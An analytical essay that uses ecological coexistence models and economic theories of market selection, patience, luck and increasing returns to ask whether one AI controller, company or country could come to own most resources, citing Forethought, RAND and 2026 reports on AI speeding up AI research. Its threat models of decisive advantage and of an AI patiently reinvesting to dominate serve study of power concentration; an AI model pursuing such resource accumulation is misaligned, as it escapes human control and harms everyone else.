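In 2018 Joshua Goldford and colleagues reported that many species could persist together on one supplied source of carbon. *Nutrient dominance governs the assembly of microbial communities in mixed nutrient environments* describes a similar method, in which researchers put soil bacteria into liquid with a simple food such as glucose and moved a small sample to fresh liquid every 48 hours, ten times in all. Stable communities of several species routinely formed, even though the carbon supply limited growth. The same food produced similar mixtures of bacterial families, but the genera varied widely, so the environment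 largely determined which roles existed but had much less effect on which organisms filled them.

Cross-feeding can also sustain coexistence when the food changes. *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species* reports that the same four species coexisted in 31 different nutrient conditions over eight transfers. But *Diverse Microbial Communities Assemble on Both Recalcitrant and Labile Carbon Sources* lists other mechanisms that can sustain many species on one food, including changes in conditions over time, so diversity alone doesn't prove cross-feeding.

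AI agents could create openings for one another in much the same way. If one agent writes large amounts of software, others can earn money by testing, insuring or repairing it. These openings last only if the first agent doesn't do that work just as well itself.

### When one species takes over

One of the best-known takeovers in ecology followed the removal of a predator. Paine (1966), in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, describes keeping the starfish *Pisaster* off a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State, about eight metres long and two metres high, from June 1963. By September, barnacles covered 60 to 80% of the available space. By the following June, mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding them out. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while an adjacent area with starfish looked unchanged. Paine expected mussels to dominate eventually, but the area had not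 reached a steady state when he published.

Predatory snails became 10 to 20 times as dense after the starfish were gone. They probably slowed the mussels down but had no apparent effect on diversity. A snail attacks one barnacle at a time and leaves the shell in place, whereas a starfish can remove 20 to 60 at once and clear the rock for other species. Similarly, a rule that only fined a dominant AI controller might do little for its rivals if the controller kept all its chips and power contracts.

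Paine counted only the larger species visible on the shore, and most of the lost species needed bare rock. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, point out that mussel beds shelter over 300 other species on the shells, in the mud beneath them and in the gaps between. Where starfish keep the mussels down, the total is only about 45. So after the mussels took over, more species lived on the shore even though fewer held the rock. A dominant AI platform could have the same effect, with hundreds of specialised agents running on computers that all belong to one controller.

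Sometimes the species that dominates a community depends on the community's history. In *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, Lopes, Amor and Gore (2024) grew six species found in the respiratory tract and obtained four different stable communities under the same external conditions, each dominated by a different species. They traced this to cooperative growth, in which a population grows better when it is already dense. If AI agents similarly benefit from being large already, the same competitors could produce different winners depending on which one got ahead first.

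Biological invasions test whether an established community can keep a newcomer out. In the 2025 experiment, Hu and colleagues added a new species to their 17 bacterial communities after six days, using seven to nine different invaders for each community. To count as successful, an invader needed only to exceed 0.08% of the community on day 12. Only 1 of 60 attempts succeeded in communities with steady numbers, compared with 8 of 61 in fluctuating ones. Stronger interactions between species made successful invasions rarer but more damaging. An economy that had kept out many small AI competitors could therefore still be vulnerable to the next one.

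### Types can survive while owners disappear

Lenski's bacteria also show that the number of types is a poor guide to the number of controllers. Suppose that when the L and S types first separated, each cell had its own controller, who also controlled all its descendants. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* notes that new mutations kept spreading through each type afterwards, even in populations where the types coexisted for over 10,000 generations. Because these bacteria reproduce by dividing, a new mutation can reach every member of a type only if the descendants of one cell replace all the others. After one such takeover in each type, at most two controllers would be left, even though the two types would still coexist stably.

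Two owners is also the best case for plurality. Both types descended from a single cell, so if ownership had begun with that cell, there would have been only one owner throughout. An AI controller could deliberately keep several types under one owner by adapting one model to many kinds of work. Unlike a bacterium, it could also buy a rival that had found a new niche.

The experiments still help us work out where independent controllers might survive. According to Huang and colleagues, two strains can coexist if one creates a niche that it cannot itself occupy. Because one controller can run several models, the niche must be closed to the controller as well as to its model. Auditing might be such a niche. The controller of a dominant agent could build an excellent program for checking that agent's work, but customers who wanted an independent check would have good reason to buy one from someone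 else.

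## How small differences in skill, patience and luck compound into wealth

A controller without a protected niche has to keep pace with its rivals, because even a small shortfall in growth adds up. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and grow at constant, continuously compounded rates r₁ and r₂. After t years, the ratio of their resources is

e^((r₁ − r₂)t)

The leader has 99% of the total when this ratio reaches 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so that takes about 4.6/(r₁ − r₂) years. This time depends only on the difference between the growth rates, so it is the same whether the two agents grow at 3% and 2% a year or at 103% and 102%.

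| Growth gap per year | Time to 99%, starting as one of two equals | Time to 99%, starting as one of fifty equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 460 years | 849 years |
| 10 points | 46 years | 85 years |
| 50 points | 9 years | 17 years |

In the last column, the leader starts with 2% and its 49 rivals all grow at the same slower rate. The leader takes less than twice as long to reach 99% as it would against one rival. How long the gap lasts matters much more. Against one rival, a one-point gap would have had to open in about 1566 to give the leader 99% today, and few families or firms keep any advantage that long. A 50-point gap would produce the same share in only nine years.

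### Better predictions

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) shows how fast a gambler can grow rich from private information. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker pays even money. A gambler who stakes a fifth of their money on heads each time will be up 22% after six heads and four tails. One who stakes half will be down 29%, despite knowing the odds just as well, and one who stakes everything will be broke after the first tails. Staking a fifth maximises long-run growth. Splitting all the money between heads and tails in proportion to their true probabilities, 60 to 40, gives the same result. Kelly found that at fair odds, the maximum growth rate equals the amount of information the gambler receives per bet.

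When agents bet against one another, their own bets set the odds. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example with two possible events, A and B, and agents that split their savings between the two according to how likely they think each is. Suppose A happens 60% of the time. One agent knows this, and an equally rich rival thinks the chance is 50%. A claim that pays $1 if A happens would cost 55 cents, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. The ratio of the accurate agent's wealth to its rival's rises by 20% each time A happens and falls by 20% each time B happens. The accurate agent therefore gains about 2% a round on its rival on average, and would have 99% of the total wealth after about 228 rounds.

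Economists call this market selection. It favours the most accurate agent present, even if that agent's estimate is wrong. If the most accurate estimate in the market is 57%, the agent who holds it ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at 57 cents.

Agents also differ in how much they spend. An agent's discount factor, β, is the weight it gives to spending in the next period relative to spending now, so a patient agent has a β close to 1. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives if markets are complete, which means that agents can trade claims on every possible event. When each period's events are independent of the last, the test is an index:

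log βᵢ − D(p‖pᵢ)

Here p is the true probability distribution and pᵢ is what agent i believes. D(p‖pᵢ) is the sum of p(s) log(p(s)/pᵢ(s)) over all possible events s. It is zero if the agent's beliefs are right and grows as they get worse. If an agent's index is below the highest in the market, its share shrinks towards zero. An accurate agent can therefore lose to a patient one. Suppose again that A happens 60% of the time:

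| | Patient agent | Accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, β | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Believed chance of A | 55% | 60% |
| log β | −0.0101 | −0.0513 |
| Belief error, D | 0.0051 | 0 |
| Index | −0.0151 | −0.0513 |

Suppose both agents bet in proportion to their beliefs, but the patient agent spends 1% of its wealth each period and the accurate agent spends 5%. If they start with equal wealth, the patient agent has 99% of the total after about 127 periods. It would still win if it put the chance of A at 46%, wrongly treating A as the less likely event.

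The index doesn't include attitudes to risk, although the size of the stake decided the outcome in the coin example. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, attribute this difference to how agents save. In their 1992 model, each agent followed a fixed rule for how much to save. Among agents that save equally, the one that bets in proportion to the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth, and if nobody bets that way, an inaccurate agent can outlast an accurate one. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let agents choose how much to save and found that the accurate ones prosper most if all are equally patient. An AI agent whose developer fixes its rate of reinvestment is closer to the 1992 case, so it could have the best forecasts and still lose by betting too much or too little on them.

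The theorem also assumes that the total to be divided stays within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley warn in their 2008 survey that the theorem may fail if the total grows too quickly. This is a serious limitation here, because an AI economy might grow very fast.

Several agents can tie for the highest index, for example if each is wrong in a different way. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that their shares can still swing widely. The agents with the most extreme beliefs in the group survive, but each consumes nearly everything in some periods and almost nothing in others. If there are more than three possible events, an agent whose beliefs lie in the middle of the group disappears.

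Agents that learn can close a gap in accuracy, but the slower learner may still lose. Blume and Easley found that, among agents that update by Bayes' rule and consider the truth possible, the market favours those with fewer unknowns to estimate. By a standard approximation, each extra unknown divides an agent's wealth by the square root of the number of rounds. An agent with one more unknown than its rival would be behind by very roughly 100 to 1 after 10,000 rounds, and by 1,000 to 1 only after a million. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives a more general test based on regret, the growth an agent has missed relative to a benchmark strategy. An agent survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount.

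*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) found that selection against wrong beliefs is extremely slow in a calibrated model of investors. But the speed depends on how often agents bet. The 228 rounds in the earlier example would take 228 years at one round a year, but less than four hours at one a minute.

### A betting market of Claude agents

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested market selection on copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents bet in a parimutuel market, the system that many racetracks use. All stakes go into a pool, which is divided among those who bet on the actual outcome, in proportion to how much they bet on it. The outcome was three random bits, each 0 or 1, giving eight equally likely possibilities. Each agent received a signal about the bits and divided its wealth among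 bets on the eight possibilities.

Suppose an agent puts a fraction b(x) of its wealth on outcome x, and the average fraction across the market is B(x). If x happens, the agent's wealth is multiplied by b(x)/B(x), so the logarithm of its wealth changes by log b(x) − log B(x). B(x) is the same for every agent, so it cancels when we compare two of them. This gives Qian's rule that the gap between two agents' growth rates equals the gap between the amounts of information in their forecasts. The rule is a mathematical identity if agents report the correct probabilities, so the experiment mainly tests whether Claude reports them correctly.

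Qian first asked agents for their probabilities and calculated what bets in those proportions would earn. The rule's largest error was 0.046 nats, within the limit of 0.05 that Qian had set in advance. (A nat is a unit of information, and a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.) This was a fairly weak test, because in all four arrangements the agents' signals were equally informative and the rule predicted gaps of about zero. The largest information gap, about 0.085 nats, arose because one agent was too cautious, and the largest error occurred in the same arrangement.

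In the live market, three agents observed the same bit. One always saw it correctly, another saw it wrongly 10% of the time, and the third saw it wrongly 25% of the time. Qian ran the market five times, for 40 rounds each. The best-informed agent finished every run with at least 99.9% of the pool. This fits the rule, under which that agent gains 0.325 nats a round on its nearest rival and should pass 99.9% after about 21 rounds.

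In another live market, two "clones" saw the same bit and a third agent saw a different one. The clones should have finished equal, but did so in only two of the five runs. In two others they split their wealth 75–25 and 62.5–37.5. Qian couldn't score the fifth, because in one round nobody had backed the actual outcome. The paper's explanation is that clones bet everything on their favourite outcome, so one is eliminated the first time they disagree. The final shares don't quite fit this, since the poorer clone still had at least a quarter of the pair's wealth. But there must have been some overbetting, because no wealth would have moved if all three agents had spread their stakes evenly over the four outcomes that fitted their signals.

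The pool in Qian's market never grew, so one agent could gain only what others lost. Agents also couldn't spend money, enter, leave or buy a better signal. In a growing economy, a controller with slightly worse forecasts can still build a data centre that pays for itself, and its share may shrink much more slowly than a similar agent's share did in Qian's market.

The paper also suggests a way for losing agents to catch up. Qian designed two signals that were worthless separately but together revealed one bit of information. A Claude agent that saw both produced a forecast worth 0.62 nats, out of a possible 0.69. Two controllers with poor information might similarly do well by sharing it.

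### Patience

The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) derives this outcome from a model in which households discount the future at different rates.

The return on capital falls as capital becomes more plentiful, and households can't borrow against future wages. A household adds to its capital only if the return is above 1/β − 1, which is 5.3% a year for an impatient household with a β of 0.95 and 1.0% for a patient one with a β of 0.99. Once saving pushes the return below 5.3%, the impatient household begins to sell its capital and spend the proceeds, while the patient household keeps accumulating until the return falls to 1.0%. This works like Tilman's R* rule, with the return on capital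 in place of the scarce nutrient. Mitra and Sorger prove in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that the most patient household in an economy of this kind owns all the capital after a finite time.

The impatient household still has its wages, but an AI agent may have no equivalent, because it needs chips to work and must rent them once it has sold its own.

Patience is also harder to copy than a forecasting method. A controller can match a more patient rival's growth only by spending less on what it wants. An AI whose goal can wait for centuries could reinvest everything it earns, while a company with shareholders to pay could not.

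### Luck

Agents with identical skill and patience can still become very unequal. In the yard-sale model, which Chakraborti proposed in 2002, pairs of agents bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) explains that one agent, the "oligarch", nevertheless ends up with the wealth.

Suppose two agents have $50 each and repeatedly bet 20% of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin toss. After the first toss, one has $60 and the other $40. If the poorer agent wins the next toss, it gains 20% of $40 and has only $48. A win and a loss together multiply its wealth by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so its wealth typically shrinks by about 2% a toss even though the coin is fair. The split can't settle while both agents have money, because the next toss always moves some of it. But since every bet is fair,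 an agent that starts with 10% of the wealth has a 10% chance of ending up with all of it.

A gambler following Kelly's rule would stake nothing on a fair coin. The yard-sale result therefore applies to agents that can't avoid such bets or don't recognise them. Later versions of the model include redistribution, which limits the oligarch's share of wealth, and better odds for the richer agent, which increase it. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) shows that when the richer agent's advantage outweighs redistribution, the oligarch's share rises along an S-shaped logistic curve.

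A different kind of exchange can stop luck from producing an oligarch. Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, describe the wealth Wᵢ of agent i by

dWᵢ/dt = ηᵢWᵢ + J(W̄ − Wᵢ)

where W̄ is average wealth and ηᵢ is a random return, with the same average for everyone and a variability set by σ. Each agent spends a fraction J of its wealth per year on what others produce, and receives an equal share of everyone's spending. Rich agents therefore lose wealth through trade and poor agents gain it. Without trade, random gains and losses accumulate until a few agents have nearly everything. With trade among all agents, no single agent keeps a large fraction of the wealth in a very large population. *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics* (2026) restates this result, noting that the distribution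 is still broad.

The chance that an agent's wealth exceeds some high level W falls as 1/W^μ, where μ = 1 + J/σ². If σ is 10% and J is 1% a year, μ is 2, and the richest of N agents has very roughly √N times the typical wealth. The richest agent would then hold about 1% of all wealth among 10,000 agents and about 14% among 50. In this example, it takes about a century for rich agents to become poor and poor ones rich.

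Trade spreads wealth less effectively when agents have few partners. In simulations where agents had an average of four partners, Bouchaud and Mézard found that a few agents came to dominate when J/σ² was below about 0.3. If agents trade only with their neighbours along a line, a large population always becomes extremely unequal. Under May's criterion, by contrast, extra connections made communities less stable.

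Trade that is enough to cancel out luck may not cancel out skill. Suppose one agent in a large population grows faster than the rest by g a year before trade. Ignoring random returns, its share s changes at the rate

gs(1 − s) − Js

An agent's share stays small if its advantage g is less than J, and levels off at 1 − J/g if g is greater. When J is 1%, a two-point advantage gives an agent a 50% share, and a 50-point advantage gives it 98%. To hold the agent with the 50-point advantage to a 50% share, J would have to be 25%. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes the leader sells no more to others than anyone else does. A dominant AI controller would probably sell a great deal and could make much of what it needed itself.

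### Why the best agent may not end up with everything

Market selection works only on disagreements that agents can bet on. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that in incomplete markets, where some bets are unavailable, an agent can survive even if it is both less patient than its rivals and wrong. If nobody trades claims on an event, other agents can't win money from one that misjudges the event's probability. AI controllers might disagree about many things they can't bet on, such as whether a training method will still work at ten times the scale.

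In incomplete markets, agents can gain from mistaken beliefs. In an example Blume and Easley describe, optimists bid up the price of an asset so far that accurate agents prefer to spend their money now. The optimists save more and eventually dominate the market. But Blume and Easley also report Sandroni's point that incomplete markets still favour accurate agents with logarithmic utility, the preferences that lead to Kelly's rule.

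Agents that learn from market prices may also coexist. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* adds agents whose beliefs depend partly on the market consensus. Suppose the true chance of A is 50%, agent X's own estimate is 60% and agent Y's is 40%, and each bets on the average of its own estimate and the market price. When Y has nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 40 cents, so X bets as if the chance were about 50%, which is right, and gains on Y. When X has nearly all the wealth, Y gains for the same reason. Stable coexistence requires this pattern, in which each agent gains when it has little of the wealth.

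Good information also costs money. Blume and Easley cite a model by Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information, and uninformed traders don't vanish. If an AI agent has to spend heavily on computing to improve its forecasts slightly, a cheaper and less accurate rival may keep up.

The survival index assumes that agents who dislike risk more also dislike uneven spending over time more. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, lets the two dislikes vary separately. For a broad range of plausible values of the two, agents with less accurate beliefs then coexist with agents whose beliefs are more accurate, or even dominate them.

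QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains how. An optimist puts more money into risky assets and so earns a higher return on average. It may also save more, because it expects high returns. But its larger bets make its wealth more volatile, which lowers long-run growth. For both agents to survive, each one's wealth must grow faster than the other's when it has almost nothing, which is the invasion test from ecology again. In this model, that can happen only if agents dislike risk more than they dislike uneven spending over time.

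Spending can also cancel out skill. An agent that earns 12% a year and spends 5% of its wealth grows more slowly than one that earns 10% and spends 2%. Blume and Easley describe Dutta and Radner's result that firms maximising the expected value of their dividends pay out so much, and keep so limited a reserve, that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. An AI controller that served its owners well could fail in the same way, while one that hoarded its earnings survived.

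New entrants may prevent the leader from owning all the capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) adds a steady inflow of agents with no initial wealth to a model like Ramsey's. Depending on conditions, either the most patient agents still own all the capital or less patient ones keep some.

Entrants that bring new capital dilute the leader's share. Suppose outsiders put new capital worth 5% of the AI economy into new rivals every year. A leader with a ten-percentage-point growth advantage would then level off at about half of the total, by the same arithmetic as for trade. But if AI agents came to own most of the wider economy, outsiders would have much less capital to invest.

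## When a lead makes growth faster

In most of the examples so far, a leading controller grew at a steady percentage rate and took decades to pull away unless its advantage was large. If its growth rate rises with its size, even a modest lead can become overwhelming much sooner. If growth instead gets harder with size, smaller rivals will catch up without any help.

### Three kinds of growth

Suppose two agents grow independently, without trading, copying or fighting. Let S be an agent's size, which could mean its wealth, its compute or its capability, and let

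dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Dividing by S gives the agent's percentage growth rate, S^(−β). What happens to a lead depends on the sign of β:

- If β is positive, the larger agent grows at a lower percentage rate, and the ratio of the two sizes tends to 1.
- If β is zero, both agents grow at the same percentage rate, and the ratio never changes.
- If β is negative, the larger agent grows at a higher percentage rate. This is the case of increasing returns. In the equation, the leader becomes infinitely large at a finite time, while its rival is still finite.

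The table shows what happens to two agents that start with sizes of 0.6 and 0.4.

| β | Size at time t | Leader's share at t = 0 | At t = 1 | At t = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S₀ + t | 60% | 53% | 52% |
| 0 | S₀e^t | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| −1 | S₀/(1 − S₀t) | 60% | 69% | 93% |

The bottom row shows hyperbolic growth. The leader's first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, the next 0.42 and the next 0.21. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the leader would double infinitely many times before t = 1.67. No real economy could do this, so hyperbolic growth has to stop at some point, and the outcome depends on how much the leader has grown by then. The leader reaches 99% of the total only after growing 196-fold, while its rival roughly triples. If growth stopped after the leader had grown tenfold, it would have 86%. A leader that started with 51% would have only 58% after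 growing tenfold, and would need to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99%.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until it produced more than 99% of the world's output.

The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Today, a country can use its output to build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could do both. Doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output, and if the larger workforce also finds better methods, output more than doubles. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the hyperbolic formula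 Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y is output and k sets the pace. The bottom row of the table uses this formula with k = 1.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. For one of them to outgrow the world in this way, its output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off while the other 75% kept trading, the rest of the world would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a leader needs more than half of world output, alone or together with its trading partners.

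The US might plausibly come to produce more than half of world output if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If US output, now 25% of the world's, grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half. The same 50% threshold applies to AI controllers. A controller with 40% of all resources could lose to rivals with the other 60%, provided they traded with one another, shut it out and stayed united.

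A leader that depends on suppliers would lose output if it stopped trading. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the US would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print them. Suppose a sudden break cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and if output doubled every year, the leader's output would recover in about 19 months. Forethought suggests that a leader might accept such a loss, reduce its dependence gradually to avoid it, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

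But the losses might not be equal. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to a half, its share would drop from 60% to 50% and it would lose its majority. A monopoly supplier can also threaten to stop selling to the leader until a rival catches up. It might demand so much of the profit that the leader no longer grew faster than its rivals.

A majority that shuts out the minority also sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 people with equal resources trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Repeating the split leaves 14 people, then 8, 5, 3 and finally two equals, neither of whom has a majority. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. But they might also take the risk, trust a shared ideology to prevent later splits, or use AI to make binding promises.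 The precedent matters least for a single AI controller that owns a majority by itself, since it has no partners who could break away.

Growth alone may not make a lead permanent, because followers should catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a leader that claimed most of the rest could keep its share even after rivals had matched its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the resources in space.

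### Whether copying can keep up

Forethought takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Followers can adopt a new technology with much less work than the leader needed to discover it. This is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the US for long periods. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on techniques from US developers. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made it easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

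A leading country would give up sales by keeping its AI technology from spreading. AI is most useful when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the US. American AI companies would earn more by helping German manufacturers build robots than by refusing, and the robots would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It might make that effort after a small group seized power, or as part of an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

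Copying might still be too slow to matter. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that decisive advantages could emerge even if technology progressed gradually (cited in Sytsma, 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). His reasoning was that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, however fast the leader's AI works. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 100 times as fast, and a follower's engineers need a year to copy a product. By the time they finish, the leader has made as much progress as would have taken a century without AI, and the copy is far out of date. Leaks might also stop if AI systems held the secrets and few people knew them.

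This reply is convincing only if the follower's AI is far behind. If both sides have equally good AI, copying should speed up about as much as invention, because the copier is solving the same problem with more clues. Weaker AI would help less. If it made the follower's copying 20 times as fast, the follower would need 18 days, and in that time the leader would make as much progress as used to take five years. A follower that could rent the leader's own AI would do better, but a leader trying to dominate might refuse to rent it out or instruct it not to help with copying.

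Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, has built a model in which copying and increasing returns compete. It follows a leading bloc and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in the use of AI across the economy, and in hardware. Better technology encourages wider use. Wider use provides data and experience that improve the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. Leaving out hardware and constant terms, the technology gap x and the usage gap z follow

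dx/dt = −ax + pz

dz/dt = qx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which each gap would close on its own, through copying and other kinds of catching up. The number p measures how strongly wider use improves the leader's technology, and q measures how strongly better technology widens its use. The gaps shrink if pq is less than ab and grow if pq is greater.

Suppose a is 0.2 a year and b is 0.3, so ab is 0.06. If p and q are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is less than ab, and the lead fades. If p and q are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower keeps copying and neither gap would grow by itself. In this second case, the gaps eventually widen by only about 5% a year.

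An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, would widen the technology gap even if usage didn't contribute. Sytsma finds that such an explosion is enough to produce lasting dominance but isn't necessary, because the loop through usage and investment can produce it too. In thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, some leads faded and others compounded into extreme dominance. Since nobody knows the right values for the main parameters, the simulations can't be used to estimate how likely each outcome is. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under its owners' control. A companion article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites Britain's industrial lead as one that spread to other countries despite efforts to prevent it.

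### One company against the world

A country that outgrew the rest of the world would still contain millions of separate controllers. Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which would be closer to domination as defined here.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying up most AI chips. It would then have to acquire most of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, far too much to buy even at $1 trillion a year, so the company would instead have to build factories and robots that could build more of themselves.

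Suppose the company started with $1 trillion of such capital and had nine months before its monopoly ended. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion in that time. Davidson estimates that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, so the same growth would take about nine years. He later judged faster doubling more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene, since the company could use its factories to make weapons. But copying would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company would find it easier to refuse trades that helped its rivals. Forethought considers success plausible but unlikely.

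### Doubling time and lead time

A more general test, which covers the company's problem, compares the length of the lead with the time capability takes to double. If the follower improves along the same path as the leader but L months behind, and capability doubles every T months, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower.

| Time to double capability | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
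|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

When T is constant, a fixed lead time gives a constant advantage. If T gets shorter as capability rises, as with a negative β, the same lead time gives a growing advantage. If T gets longer, the advantage shrinks. Capability has no natural unit, so a model that scores twice as high on some measure won't necessarily earn twice as much or win twice as many contests.

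Training time also limits how fast an agent can improve. If each new model requires a training run of three to six months, a six-month lead allows only one or two new generations. An agent that could improve its tools or learn new skills between training runs would face less delay. Even then, it would have to turn its capability into resources before the lead ran out. Breaking into a rival's computers might take days, but building power stations or winning elections usually takes years.

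### AI research in 2026

There is direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

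The main measurement reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

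*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally to progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these also matter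 equally, and the supply of compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster than before, researchers must work about nine times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need a further speed-up to sustain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up, close to the twelvefold figure that Anthropic staff report informally.

Cotra warns that the process could compound, with better AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In the growth equation, this would require a negative β, meaning that each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. A single doubling of the pace doesn't show this, because a one-off jump to a higher steady rate would look much the same after a year. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would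 prevent further acceleration over the next year.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) shows that AI's help with research is still uneven. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

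Tasks that AI does badly can hold up the rest. If AI makes half of a project ten times as fast and does nothing for the other half, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) acknowledges that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from growing as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

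### Whether faster progress widens leads

Faster progress doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the leader and the follower. Suppose two developers each improve by one point a year on some scale of capability, and the leader is one point ahead, so its lead time is a year. If both start improving twice as fast, the leader is still one point ahead, but its lead time falls to six months. If only the leader speeds up, it will be two points ahead after a year. The follower would then need two years to reach the level the leader had reached by then, or one year if it could also double its pace.

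Much therefore depends on how soon rivals get the same help. METR studied one developer, so its estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals, and OpenAI also believes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research. Rivals can rent released models, but developers use their newest models internally first, so they get each speed-up earlier. Rivals also need enough money to run the agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which few small rivals could afford.

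The source of the progress also affects how easily rivals can catch up. A rival that learns of a better algorithm from a publication or a new employee can start using it without building a data centre. But researchers need compute to test new ideas, as Cotra points out, so a rival with few chips might keep copying algorithms without being able to discover new ones.

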